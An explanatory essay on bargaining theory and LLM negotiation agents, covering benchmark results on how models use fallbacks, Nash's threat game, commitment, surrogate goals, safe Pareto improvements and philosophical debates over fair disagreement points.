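Because the fallback is always zero, the experiment cannot show how much a better fallback is worth. It does show how models respond to patience, another source of bargaining power. When each round of delay cost the retailer 60% and the supplier 10%, theory predicted that the retailer would get about 13% of the surplus, but models playing the retailer got 40.2%. With the rates swapped, theory predicted about 91%, and the models got 70.9%. The retailer's share rose by 31 percentage points, about two-fifths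 of the predicted 78. The deals in the Aberdeen experiment fell short of the theory in much the same way.

Both studies used GPT-4o-mini, and patience affected the division in the supply game even among the oldest and weakest models. Greater capability therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the supply agents responded and the house agents mostly didn't. The form of the information probably matters too. A discount factor enters directly into the payoffs, and both supply agents knew it. A prompt that mentions "several options" leaves the model to work out what they are worth, and the other side doesn't see that prompt.

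The choice of model can affect the price more than a better fallback does. When two copies of the same model bargained over a supply contract, the buyer got 91% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 54% with Google's Gemini-3-Pro and 38% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With the laptop's $500 surplus, those shares would mean prices of about $543, $731 and $810, though the comparison is rough because a laptop sale differs from a supply contract. Under Nash's formula, a $100 improvement in the owner's fallback adds only $50 to the price.

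These shares also depend on the opponent. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against models from the other two companies. Under the weighted Nash formula, a seller with a bargaining weight of 27% should gain 73 cents from each extra dollar of fallback value, if it uses its fallback.

### Knowing the other side's limit

A good price also depends on the other side's fallback, which an agent usually has to guess. Even when agents know what the other side wants, they may not benefit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, language models bargained over several attributes at once, and some received information about their partner's preferences. Their reasoning reflected those preferences accurately from early on, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals.

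Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 language models bargained over a price 1,800 times against a program whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. GPT-5.2 put the program's moves into words but did not influence its offers. Because the researchers knew all the program's rules, they could calculate how much an ideal opponent would earn against it.

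They then gave some of the models the exact probabilities of the program's hidden characteristics, given everything the program had done so far. In a separate condition, they gave the models the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its usual earnings and the ideal agent's, while the true values closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini earned slightly less with the probabilities than without them, and even the true values closed only 2% of its gap.

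In the laptop case, an owner's agent running on Opus 4.7 would benefit greatly from learning that the buyer can pay up to $1,000, but much less from learning that there is a 60% chance she can pay more than $900. An agent that knows the buyer's limit can ask for a price just below it, but one that knows only probabilities has to weigh a higher price against a greater risk of refusal.

This may also explain why *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found no reliable benefit from accurate information. An agent that knows the other side's preferences over several attributes still has to find a package that gives the other side what it values most in exchange for something worth more to the agent.

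Conversation can also distract an agent from the numbers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all 13 models earned less when the program's messages reflected its true stance than when they revealed little. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure made their play erratic. The loss ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus, or about $5 to $32 in the laptop case. The 11 models also tested on real products with Amazon price histories all lost less in that test, probably because a familiar market price was a more reliable guide.

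### Refusing a bad deal

An agent can misuse its fallback by accepting a deal that is worse than the fallback or by walking away from one that is better. The two failure rates have to be read together, because an agent that refuses every deal never accepts a bad one. In TERMS-Bench, for example, GPT-4o-mini made no deals in the 600 talks in which no price suited both sides, but it also failed to reach a deal in almost half of the talks in which one was possible.

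| Study | Models | Deals worse than a party's fallback | No deal when one was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 recent models | 0–0.2% | 0.1–4.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 47.8% |
| Liang and Xu | 3 flagship models | 0% | 0% |
| Liang and Xu | 3 mid-tier models | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Liang and Xu | 3 older models | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 13 models | 0–5.0% | 3.5–21.1% |

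The rates are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues' figures for bad deals cover only the talks in which no price suited both sides. In those talks, 11 of the 12 recent models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600. GLM-5.1 sometimes breached its own limit during the talks, but none of these breaches led to a deal.

Older models did much worse in the supply game, even though their prompts told them to reject any contract that would lose money. One side ended up with a losing contract in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's talks, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 2.9% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. Of the three, only Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason, meaning it could work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The other two were also the oldest models in the study, so their age could account for part of the difference.

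GPT-4o-mini never accepted a bad price in TERMS-Bench but often agreed to a bad contract in the supply game, probably because of the arithmetic involved. A retailer in the supply game has to work out what a contract is worth before comparing it with zero, whereas the agent in TERMS-Bench only has to compare the price with a limit in its prompt.

Suppose the retailer orders 40 units when demand averages 40. Demand will sometimes fall below 40, leaving the retailer with units it has paid for but can't sell. If demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, expected sales are only about 36 units, which bring in $2,161. An agent that ignores this variation will calculate revenue of $2,400 from selling all 40 units. It will therefore calculate a profit of $100 on a $2,300 contract, when the expected result is a loss of $139.

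In 79% of the losing contracts that Liang and Xu examined, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. In the rest, the seller accepted less than its costs, which are much easier to calculate than expected revenue. The agents sounded confident in both cases, so a principal who read the transcripts for signs of doubt would probably have missed the mistakes. A separate program that checks the profit would catch them.

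The business cases in *PieArena* also suggest that arithmetic matters. Four of the 13 models respected their BATNA in less than 99% of cases: ERNIE-4.5 (95.0%), Gemini-2.5-Flash (97.5%), GPT-4.1 (97.8%) and Grok-3 (98.0%). The last three also scored only between 5% and 15% on the benchmark's measure of computational accuracy. Yet they rarely violated their BATNA, which shows that many offers are easy to judge without exact calculation.

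These figures probably overstate how well language models in general use their fallback, because the tournament excluded the models most likely to accept bad deals. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept only those that reliably walked away in a test case where no deal was possible and respected their BATNA in another.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that even frontier models accept deals that lose money and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. In its tournament, five frontier models bargained with one another 15,000 times, each given only its own reservation value. The contrast with TERMS-Bench may be partly due to the opponents, since a capable language model can invent new arguments for a bad deal, while the program in TERMS-Bench follows fixed rules.

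### When walking away is reasonable

Missing some deals can be part of a good strategy. An owner's agent that holds out for $800 will lose a buyer who can pay only $750, but it may earn more on average by getting a higher price from buyers who can pay $1,000. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 missed 4.9% of the possible deals, more than any other recent model, and still earned 68.6% of the available surplus. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro missed only 0.1% but earned 52.2%. If each possible sale had a surplus of $500, the two models would earn an average of $343 and $261 per sale.

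Some missed deals may be unavoidable. As Bergemann and colleagues note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that two self-interested parties with private reservation values generally can't make every profitable trade unless someone forces them to take part or subsidises the deal. A perfect deal rate is therefore a poor target for an agent that doesn't know the other side's limit, since the agent could reach it by conceding almost everything.

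But an agent can bargain hard without losing more deals. In the same tournament, the most successful model got both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. It opened far from its own limit, then conceded gradually. A seller that does this can learn something about what a buyer can pay from the buyer's answers. If the owner's agent starts at $900 and comes down in steps, a buyer who badly wants the laptop may accept at $850, while a buyer with less to spend can wait for $700.

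A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share as a buyer and also closed the fewest deals, even though quick concessions might be expected to make agreement more likely. The late conceders that Faratin and colleagues tested waited too long instead. An agent needs to leave itself room to concede and use it before time runs out.

### What makes agents better

More capable models are much better at refusing bad deals, as the supply game shows. They also waste less of the surplus. The flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain, and the older models 91.0%. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company.

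Whether a more capable agent gets more for its principal depends on its opponent. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus against the stronger GPT-5.2, which got 52% when they swapped roles. But Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, did poorly as a seller against other companies' models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, finds that greater capability increases both the joint gains and the amount that stronger agents take from weaker ones. Someone with a weak agent could therefore get a smaller share of a larger surplus when facing a stronger opponent.

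Capable models can also bargain about as well as trained people. GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus when it negotiated a property price with business students who had just completed a negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results show how well the model bargains with a given BATNA, but not how much more it would get with a better one.

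More thinking time seems to help less than a better model. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement sooner, but the deal rate and the division of the surplus stayed about the same. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* likewise finds no reliable benefit from extra computation during the talks. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues that better general capabilities alone will not guarantee rational or fair bargaining. This is plausible for the division of the surplus, which still varies widely among strong models, but less plausible for refusing bad deals, which models have become much better at.

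Prompts and supporting software can help weaker models catch up. Zhu and colleagues added one component that keeps a running estimate of the other side's preferences and another that sets a goal and tactics for each round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, the additions raised the joint gains of Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90% of the maximum. Pairs of students averaged 87%. GPT-5 reached 96% without the additions and showed no clear improvement with them.

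In negotiations with several issues, the extra material also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's computational accuracy from 80% to 57%, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of. An agent like this might find better trades but be worse at checking whether a particular deal beats its fallback.

A deployer can also prompt an agent to act more patient, without changing how much delay actually hurts the principal. Of the factors that Liang and Xu varied in their main experiment, patience had by far the largest effect on who got what, although all the factors together explained only 15% of the variation. However, each agent knew the other's patience and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, an opponent has little reason to believe a claim of patience, because an impatient agent could just as easily make it.

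Training can change agents' behaviour, but may improve one ability at the expense of another. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then practised against a fixed frontier model with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. This brought the deal rate back up, but the models lost part of their gain in surplus share.

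The researchers blame the reward, which was the same for sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. If an owner's agent gets the same score for selling the laptop at $480 as for turning down a buyer who will never pay more, training does not teach it that keeping the laptop is worth $20 more than the sale. They suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals below the reservation value, using a wider range of opponents, and training in stages, so that the agent learns to refuse $480 before it learns to ask for $900.

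## What happens when the parties can choose the fallback?

A party that can choose its fallback gets a better deal by threatening one that would hurt the other side more than itself. Nobody has to carry out the threat for this to work, but the other side has to believe it. If talks fail anyway, the threats can leave both parties worse off than if they had made none.

### Threats first, then bargaining

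Nash analysed this case in 1953 as a two-stage game. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two commitments fix the threat point, and the parties then bargain from it according to the Nash solution.

Suppose two players can each commit to Cooperate or Threaten, and can pay each other money as part of a deal. If talks fail, they get these payoffs, with the row player's first:

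| | Column cooperates | Column threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Row threatens | 4, 0 | 1, −2 |

The largest joint total is 12, and any efficient deal reaches it. Since the players can divide it in money, the row player's share follows the same formula as the laptop sale:

u1 = 12/2 + (d1 − d2)/2.

Row therefore wants the difference d1 − d2 to be as large as possible and Column wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The difference is 0 if both cooperate, −4 if only Column threatens, 4 if only Row threatens and 3 if both do. Row can guarantee a difference of at least 3 by threatening, and Column can keep it to at most 3 by doing the same. The value of the game is therefore 3, so Row gets 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 and Column gets 4.5.

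The players still earn 12 between them, and neither carries out a threat. Row gets more than half because mutual threats would lower Row's payoff by 5 and Column's by 8, compared with mutual cooperation. Column can't improve its deal by refusing to threaten, since it would then get 4.

In the laptop case, the buyer threatens to write a review that would cost the owner $50. If writing it costs her nothing, the threat lowers the price from $750 to $725. If it takes $20 worth of her time, the price is $735, and if it takes $60 worth, the price rises to $755. The owner may also threaten the buyer, for example with a complaint to the marketplace that would cost her $50. If both threats are free to carry out, the price returns to $750, but each person would now lose $50 if the talks failed.

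A threat is worth more to a party with more bargaining weight. The buyer would gain $40 from the free threat with a weight of 0.8, but only $10 with a weight of 0.2.

### The coco value

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that the major theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same answer when two parties know the whole game and can pay each other freely. This answer is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

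The name comes from a way of splitting up the game, which Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) sets out. Any pair of payoffs (a, b) is the sum of two parts:

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both players get the same payoff, and the second is a zero-sum game. A player's coco value is the best payoff in the team game plus the value of the zero-sum game to that player. In the example above, each player gets 6 from the team game, and the zero-sum game moves 1.5 from Column to Row.

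Kalai and Kalai use a different example:

| | Column's first choice | Column's second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first choice | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Row's second choice | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The best joint total is 680, or 340 each, and the zero-sum part is worth 100 to Row, so the coco value is (440, 240). To reach it, the players choose the outcome that pays Row 600 and Column 80, and Row then gives Column 160.

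The threat point in this second game is (300, 100), and neither player would want to change its choice if talks failed. In the first game, Column would want to drop its threat, because cooperating gives it 6 instead of 4 if Row cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if Row threatens. Once Column cooperates, Row does better by cooperating too. If the players could reconsider after failed talks, both would cooperate and get 6 each.

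### Making a threat credible

Nash's answer to the first game thus depends on the players being unable to reconsider. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analysed a version without commitment, in which the parties alternate offers and talks may break down at random. Their results differed from the standard ones, which they could recover only with extra assumptions. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties play repeatedly and can sign contracts.

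A party can also make itself unable to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on this idea. He looks back on it in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, quoting his own remark that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Suppose the laptop's owner signs a contract to pay a friend $400 if he sells for less than $900. A sale at $850 would now leave him with $450, which is less than the laptop is worth to him. The buyer still gains $100 by paying $900, so she does better to pay than to walk away. The contract removes deals the owner would otherwise have accepted, but it doesn't change what happens if talks fail.

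Schelling pointed out that a delegate can serve the same purpose. The owner can send someone whose instructions are hard to change, or someone with different incentives, such as a dealer who earns a commission only on sales above $900. The arrangement puts pressure on the other side only if they know about it.

Software could make a firmer delegate than a person because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. If its deployer publishes the code, the other side can also check in advance what it will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of AIs that deploy subagents bound to auditable instructions.

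A program commits its principal only if the principal can't replace it. A seller who can edit the prompt during the talks hasn't committed to anything, and a buyer who knows this can wait for him to change it. Friendly messages and pressure can also change a language model's offers, which weakens the commitment. A separate program that blocks every sale below $900 would be harder to influence this way.

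### When both sides commit

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. In the laptop case, the owner's agent would refuse anything below $800 and the buyer's agent would refuse anything above $700, so a sale worth $500 to the two people would fail.

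The option to commit to a demand can leave both sides worse off. Suppose each side decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to lock in a demand for 60% of a $500 surplus. If only one side does, it gains $300 and the other gains $200. If neither does, each gains $250, and if both do, they gain nothing. The game has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, but the parties may not know which to expect. In the third equilibrium, each side commits with a probability of 20%. Both then commit 4% of the time, and each gains $240 on average, which is $10 less than if neither could commit.

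Greedier demands do much more damage. If each side can either stay flexible or demand 90%, each commits to the demand 80% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, so 64% of sales fail and the average gain drops to $90.

If an agent would drop its demand on learning that the other side has made an incompatible one, an opponent who expects this has a reason to demand more. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs could both follow this reasoning and stick to unconditional commitments.

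The threats in Nash's game raise a similar problem. Let q be the chance that talks fail after both players have threatened. Row then expects 7.5 − 6.5q, which is more than the 6 it gets without threats as long as q is below about 23%. At a failure rate of 10%, Row expects 6.85 and Column 3.85. Row still has a reason to threaten, although the two players together expect 1.3 less than they would without threats.

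### A seller who cannot commit

Being unable to commit can also do harm. A supplier may have to spend money on one customer's order before the two settle the price. The supplier cannot recover that money if the talks fail, and the customer can use this to push for a lower price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested several contracts that might protect a seller who invests in serving one buyer. The agents were mainly Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each game, a seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a gain of $4,000 after costs. Nobody else would pay anything for the product, so once the seller had adapted it, the buyer could offer just $1,000. The seller would then lose $7,000 by accepting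 and $8,000 by refusing.

The researchers took four of their five arrangements from a laboratory experiment with people that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product:

| Arrangement | What happens after the seller decides | People | Opus and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a non-binding price | not tested | 0% |
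| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at $15,000, and otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer a different price | 67.2% | 0% |

Under the fixed price, the buyers' agents refused to sign. They expected the seller to save the $8,000 and deliver a product worth only $10,000.

The strict option works because the buyer's only alternative to paying $15,000 is to go without the product. The buyer and the seller each gain $7,000 from an adapted product, after the seller's costs. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer can turn down the $15,000 price and then offer $1,000. The contract gives the seller no right to insist on a sale at $15,000, so the seller's fallback when the low offer arrives is no sale, as it would be without a contract.

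Since no seller adapted the product under the renegotiable option, Yao and colleagues asked buyers separately what they would pay for an adapted one. Agents new to the game offered at most $1,000. Opus buyers that had already played the opening stage offered enough to cover the seller's cost in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. All 768 sellers that received a test offer accepted it, even though none of these offers exceeded half of what they had spent.

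Hoppe and Schmitz think that people did better because a contract price gives both sides a sense of what they are entitled to. If a seller is likely to reject $1,000 as an insult, the buyer has to offer more. In effect, resentment commits human sellers to rejecting low offers. The seller agents lacked this commitment because they compared only the two losses and took the smaller one.

The agents responded to the option price rather than simply following a rule that strict options are safe. When the researchers changed that price so that adapting would lower the seller's profit, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt. Sellers' decisions also depended on who made the final offer. When the seller could name the price, every seller adapted without a contract, because it could ask for nearly the full $22,000. None adapted under the renegotiable option, which looks like protection for the seller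 but in this case capped the price, since the buyer would have used its right to buy at $15,000.

Renegotiation consisted of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the result may not hold for longer talks or for firms that deal with each other repeatedly. The comparison with people is also between two separate experiments. In theory, the investment would have been worthwhile if the seller's agent had been unable to accept less than $15,000 for an adapted product. But if the buyer's agent had also committed to paying no more than $1,000, the two commitments would have been incompatible and the $8,000 would have been wasted.

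### Surrogate goals

Some researchers accept that agents will make threats and try to reduce the harm when the threats fail. One proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which its principal doesn't care about and which other parties can threaten instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob's reputation is safe if the agent refuses.

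In the laptop case, suppose writing the review would take $20 worth of the buyer's time. The owner tells his agent to treat a threat to burn $20 of her own money exactly like the threat of a review. The price is $735 with either threat, so the buyer loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead. If the talks fail, she loses $20 either way, but the owner no longer loses $50. If they succeed, he still gets $15 less than he would have without a threat.

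A surrogate goal works only if the surrogate threat would leave the buyer no worse off than the original one, and she believes that the agent takes both equally seriously. If the two threats are equally effective, she has no reason to switch. To give her one, the owner could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this might backfire if she fails to notice the surrogate goal. The agent must also ignore the goal outside bargaining. If the goal is to prevent the burning of banknotes, for example, the owner would not want the agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn them.

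Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents, using 101 scenarios in which a language model could give in to a threat or refuse. They compared three main methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to treat both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure first detected a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary one, and finally asked the model to respond to the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals.

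Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the model's usual responses far better than the prompt did. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

These tests used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what current agents would do. Some models never gave in to ordinary threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the prompts to get sensible responses before they could test surrogate goals. In real negotiations, an agent can also make a counteroffer or take steps to limit the damage, and it is less clear what the matching response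 to a surrogate threat would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how the agents would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example of two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative, who can send the army to claim the desert or hold back. If both send armies, they go to war and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

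The countries don't know what their representatives will do, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its representative to leave the army at home, send only the country's leader to make the claim, and treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. For the representatives, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one, so they should play it the same way. But when both make a claim, each country actually gets 1 instead of losing 3. In the equilibrium where both representatives use the same strategy, each makes a claim a quarter of the time, so the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

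The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other country doing the same, or one of them could send its army against an unarmed opponent. In some games, changing only one side's instructions is enough.

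Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the parties can check afterwards, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), programs bargain as usual and then, if the result is wasteful, renegotiate, provided that both accept renegotiation.

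Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, bring in an outside investor. In the laptop example, the buyer and the owner agree that if their agents lock in incompatible demands, the sale will still go ahead, but the investor will get the whole $500 surplus. The agents have as much to lose from a clash as before, so they have no new reason to make or avoid demands. With demands for 60%, a clash happens 4% of the time, and an investor who knows this would pay up to $20 in advance for the right to the money. If the buyer and the owner split $20 equally, each gets back the $10 they lost on average through the ability to commit.

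The investor must have no influence over the talks. The parties must not learn the price of the right until the talks are over, since a high price would reveal that the investor expects a clash. They must also sell the right before making any other commitments, because otherwise they could raise its price by making a clash more likely.

### Will the parties agree to the improvement?

A change that reduces the harm from conflict may encourage people to risk it. Suppose the laptop's buyer and owner agree that each will still gain $200 if both lock in demands for 60% and clash. Locking in a demand then never leaves either side worse off than staying flexible. If both always lock in a demand, each gains $200, less than the $240 they averaged when a clash meant no sale.

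The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a party should agree to an improvement only if the other side makes the same demands as it would have without it. If each side still locked in its demand only 20% of the time, the $200 would raise the average gain from $240 to $248. What counts as "the same" is harder to define. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second comparison matters.

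The order of these steps matters for the same reason. If the laptop's owner adopts a surrogate goal first, the agent that decides how to respond to threats cares about the surrogate. If he fixes his demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will soon protect him, he can be reckless. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that early commitments, or a strict ban on AIs changing their goals, could rule out surrogate goals later.

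There may also be several safe improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Choosing between them is itself a bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make this second bargaining problem harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which programs can still settle on an improvement that leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. Those conditions include assumptions about how each side expects an opponent to act if that opponent refuses to take part.

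Oesterheld has also raised the more basic point that an improvement on the parties' default way of bargaining isn't necessarily better than every other strategy they could choose. For example, the owner might do better by credibly refusing all threats, if he could, than by using a surrogate goal, although a surrogate goal has the advantage that the buyer has no reason to resist it.

### Rules that give threats no reward

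All these proposals leave the threatener with a better deal. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on game theory, would rather change the rule that divides the gains. In Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the objection to the coco value is that it rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. A party that finds a free way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it. (Whether such a deal is fair is a separate question.)

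The coco value has this property because of the seemingly harmless axiom that a party should never lose by having more options. Diffractor rejects this axiom with the example of two drivers heading towards each other. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. Giving the first driver a steering wheel makes that driver worse off, because the other can now demand that they take turns swerving.

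Diffractor's first alternative requires each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's. This rules out threats that a party would regret carrying out. In the worked example, mutual cooperation is the only fallback that qualifies, so the players get 6 each instead of 7.5 and 4.5. In the laptop case, a buyer who would gain nothing from a review wouldn't spend $20 worth of her time posting it after talks failed, so the price returns to $750.

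But many games have more than one such fallback, and the rule doesn't determine which to use. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to three or more parties. Readers of the proposal also objected that an agent that can commit to a policy may carry out a threat it would otherwise regret, so ignoring the threat could be a mistake. They added that the rule may reward parties for changing their preferences before they bargain. For example, if the buyer's deployer made her agent want to post harsh reviews, the threat would count again.

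In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a more elaborate rule called the ROSE value. Under this rule, giving a party a button that destroys value does not change what anyone gets, however powerful the button is. Diffractor later acknowledged that ROSE was still vulnerable to some conditional threats.

A rule like this also has to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to sell. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he must either sell to Alice or throw away. Throwing it away would hurt Alice and bring Bob nothing, so ROSE treats it much like a threat and has Alice pay about one cent. Bob then can't recover the cost of his flour, which is the hold-up problem again. He can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, while refusing the deal would still save him the cost of the ingredients.

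## Is a deal fair if the fallback was not?

An even split of the surplus is only as fair as the fallbacks that define the surplus. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about which fallbacks should count, and their answers lead to different prices for the same laptop. A deal can also be lopsided because one side has a better negotiator, a separate problem that experiments with AI agents have measured much more directly.

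### The pianist and the trumpeter

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), Braithwaite arbitrates between two neighbours who can hear each other play: Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. Each would most like to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew would rather both played than neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), this was the first time a professional philosopher had formally applied game theory to a problem in ethics.

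As Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains, each musician first chooses a threat, much as in Nash's game, and the arbitrator then picks the efficient schedule that preserves the resulting difference between their payoffs. The following utilities, with Luke's first, reproduce Braithwaite's answer:

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
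| Luke plays | 5, 8 | 35, 12 |
| Luke is silent | 20, 40 | 10, 4 |

Luke and Matthew each improve their relative position by playing, whatever the other does. Without an agreement, they therefore both play, which leaves Matthew ahead by 3. In an efficient schedule, exactly one of them plays each evening. To keep Matthew ahead by 3 on average, Luke must play on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew on the other 26.

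Matthew gets more evenings because the noise bothers him less. If failed talks led to silence instead, Luke would be ahead by 6, and the same calculation would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

The calculation also needs a common unit for the two men's utilities. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount if he switched from his most cautious strategy to the one that best limits the other's payoff, while the other stayed cautious. Suppes doubted that the intricate geometry behind this assumption would persuade the two men. The assumption strongly affects the division, because if each unit of Luke's utility counted for a fifth less, they would share the evenings equally.

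### Rawls and Barry object

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, attributed Matthew's extra evenings to his "threat advantage" and changed the instruments to show the problem with relying on it. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Luke then has nothing to threaten Matthew with, so by Braithwaite's method it is fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes.

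Rawls accepted game theory as an account of how rational egoists might behave, but he argued that nobody can find out what is fair by taking the parties' preferences and positions as given. He proposed that people first agree on principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in future cases they cannot foresee. Matthew would then be unwise to propose that whoever minds noise least should play most, because his next neighbour might be a drummer who minds it even less than he does.

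This test applies to shared rules and institutions, and Rawls warned against demanding that every transaction be just in itself. It bears more on whether a marketplace should allow hostile reviews than on the price of one laptop. His later work has the same focus. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls denies that threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments can be the basis of political justice.

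Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, objected instead that Braithwaite and his critics had all tried to divide utility when they should have divided opportunity. If that is right, Matthew's tolerance for noise seems irrelevant to how many evenings he should have. Barry later broadened the argument in *Theories of Justice*. According to Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, the broader argument is that bargaining advantages cannot support an impartial agreement because they rest on power that people did not choose.

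Treating every threat advantage as unfair would condemn many bargains. A union's right to strike is a threat advantage, and many people think it makes wages fairer. A way to distinguish acceptable pressure from unacceptable pressure would help.

### Gauthier moves the starting point

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, kept the idea that justice comes from a bargain but restricted what people may bring to it. The starting point had to exclude anything a person gained by making someone else worse off. Gauthier called this condition the proviso and derived it from John Locke's rule that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. He rejected the economist James Buchanan's suggestion that bargaining start from what people would get by acting uncooperatively, and John Harsanyi's that it start from the threat point.

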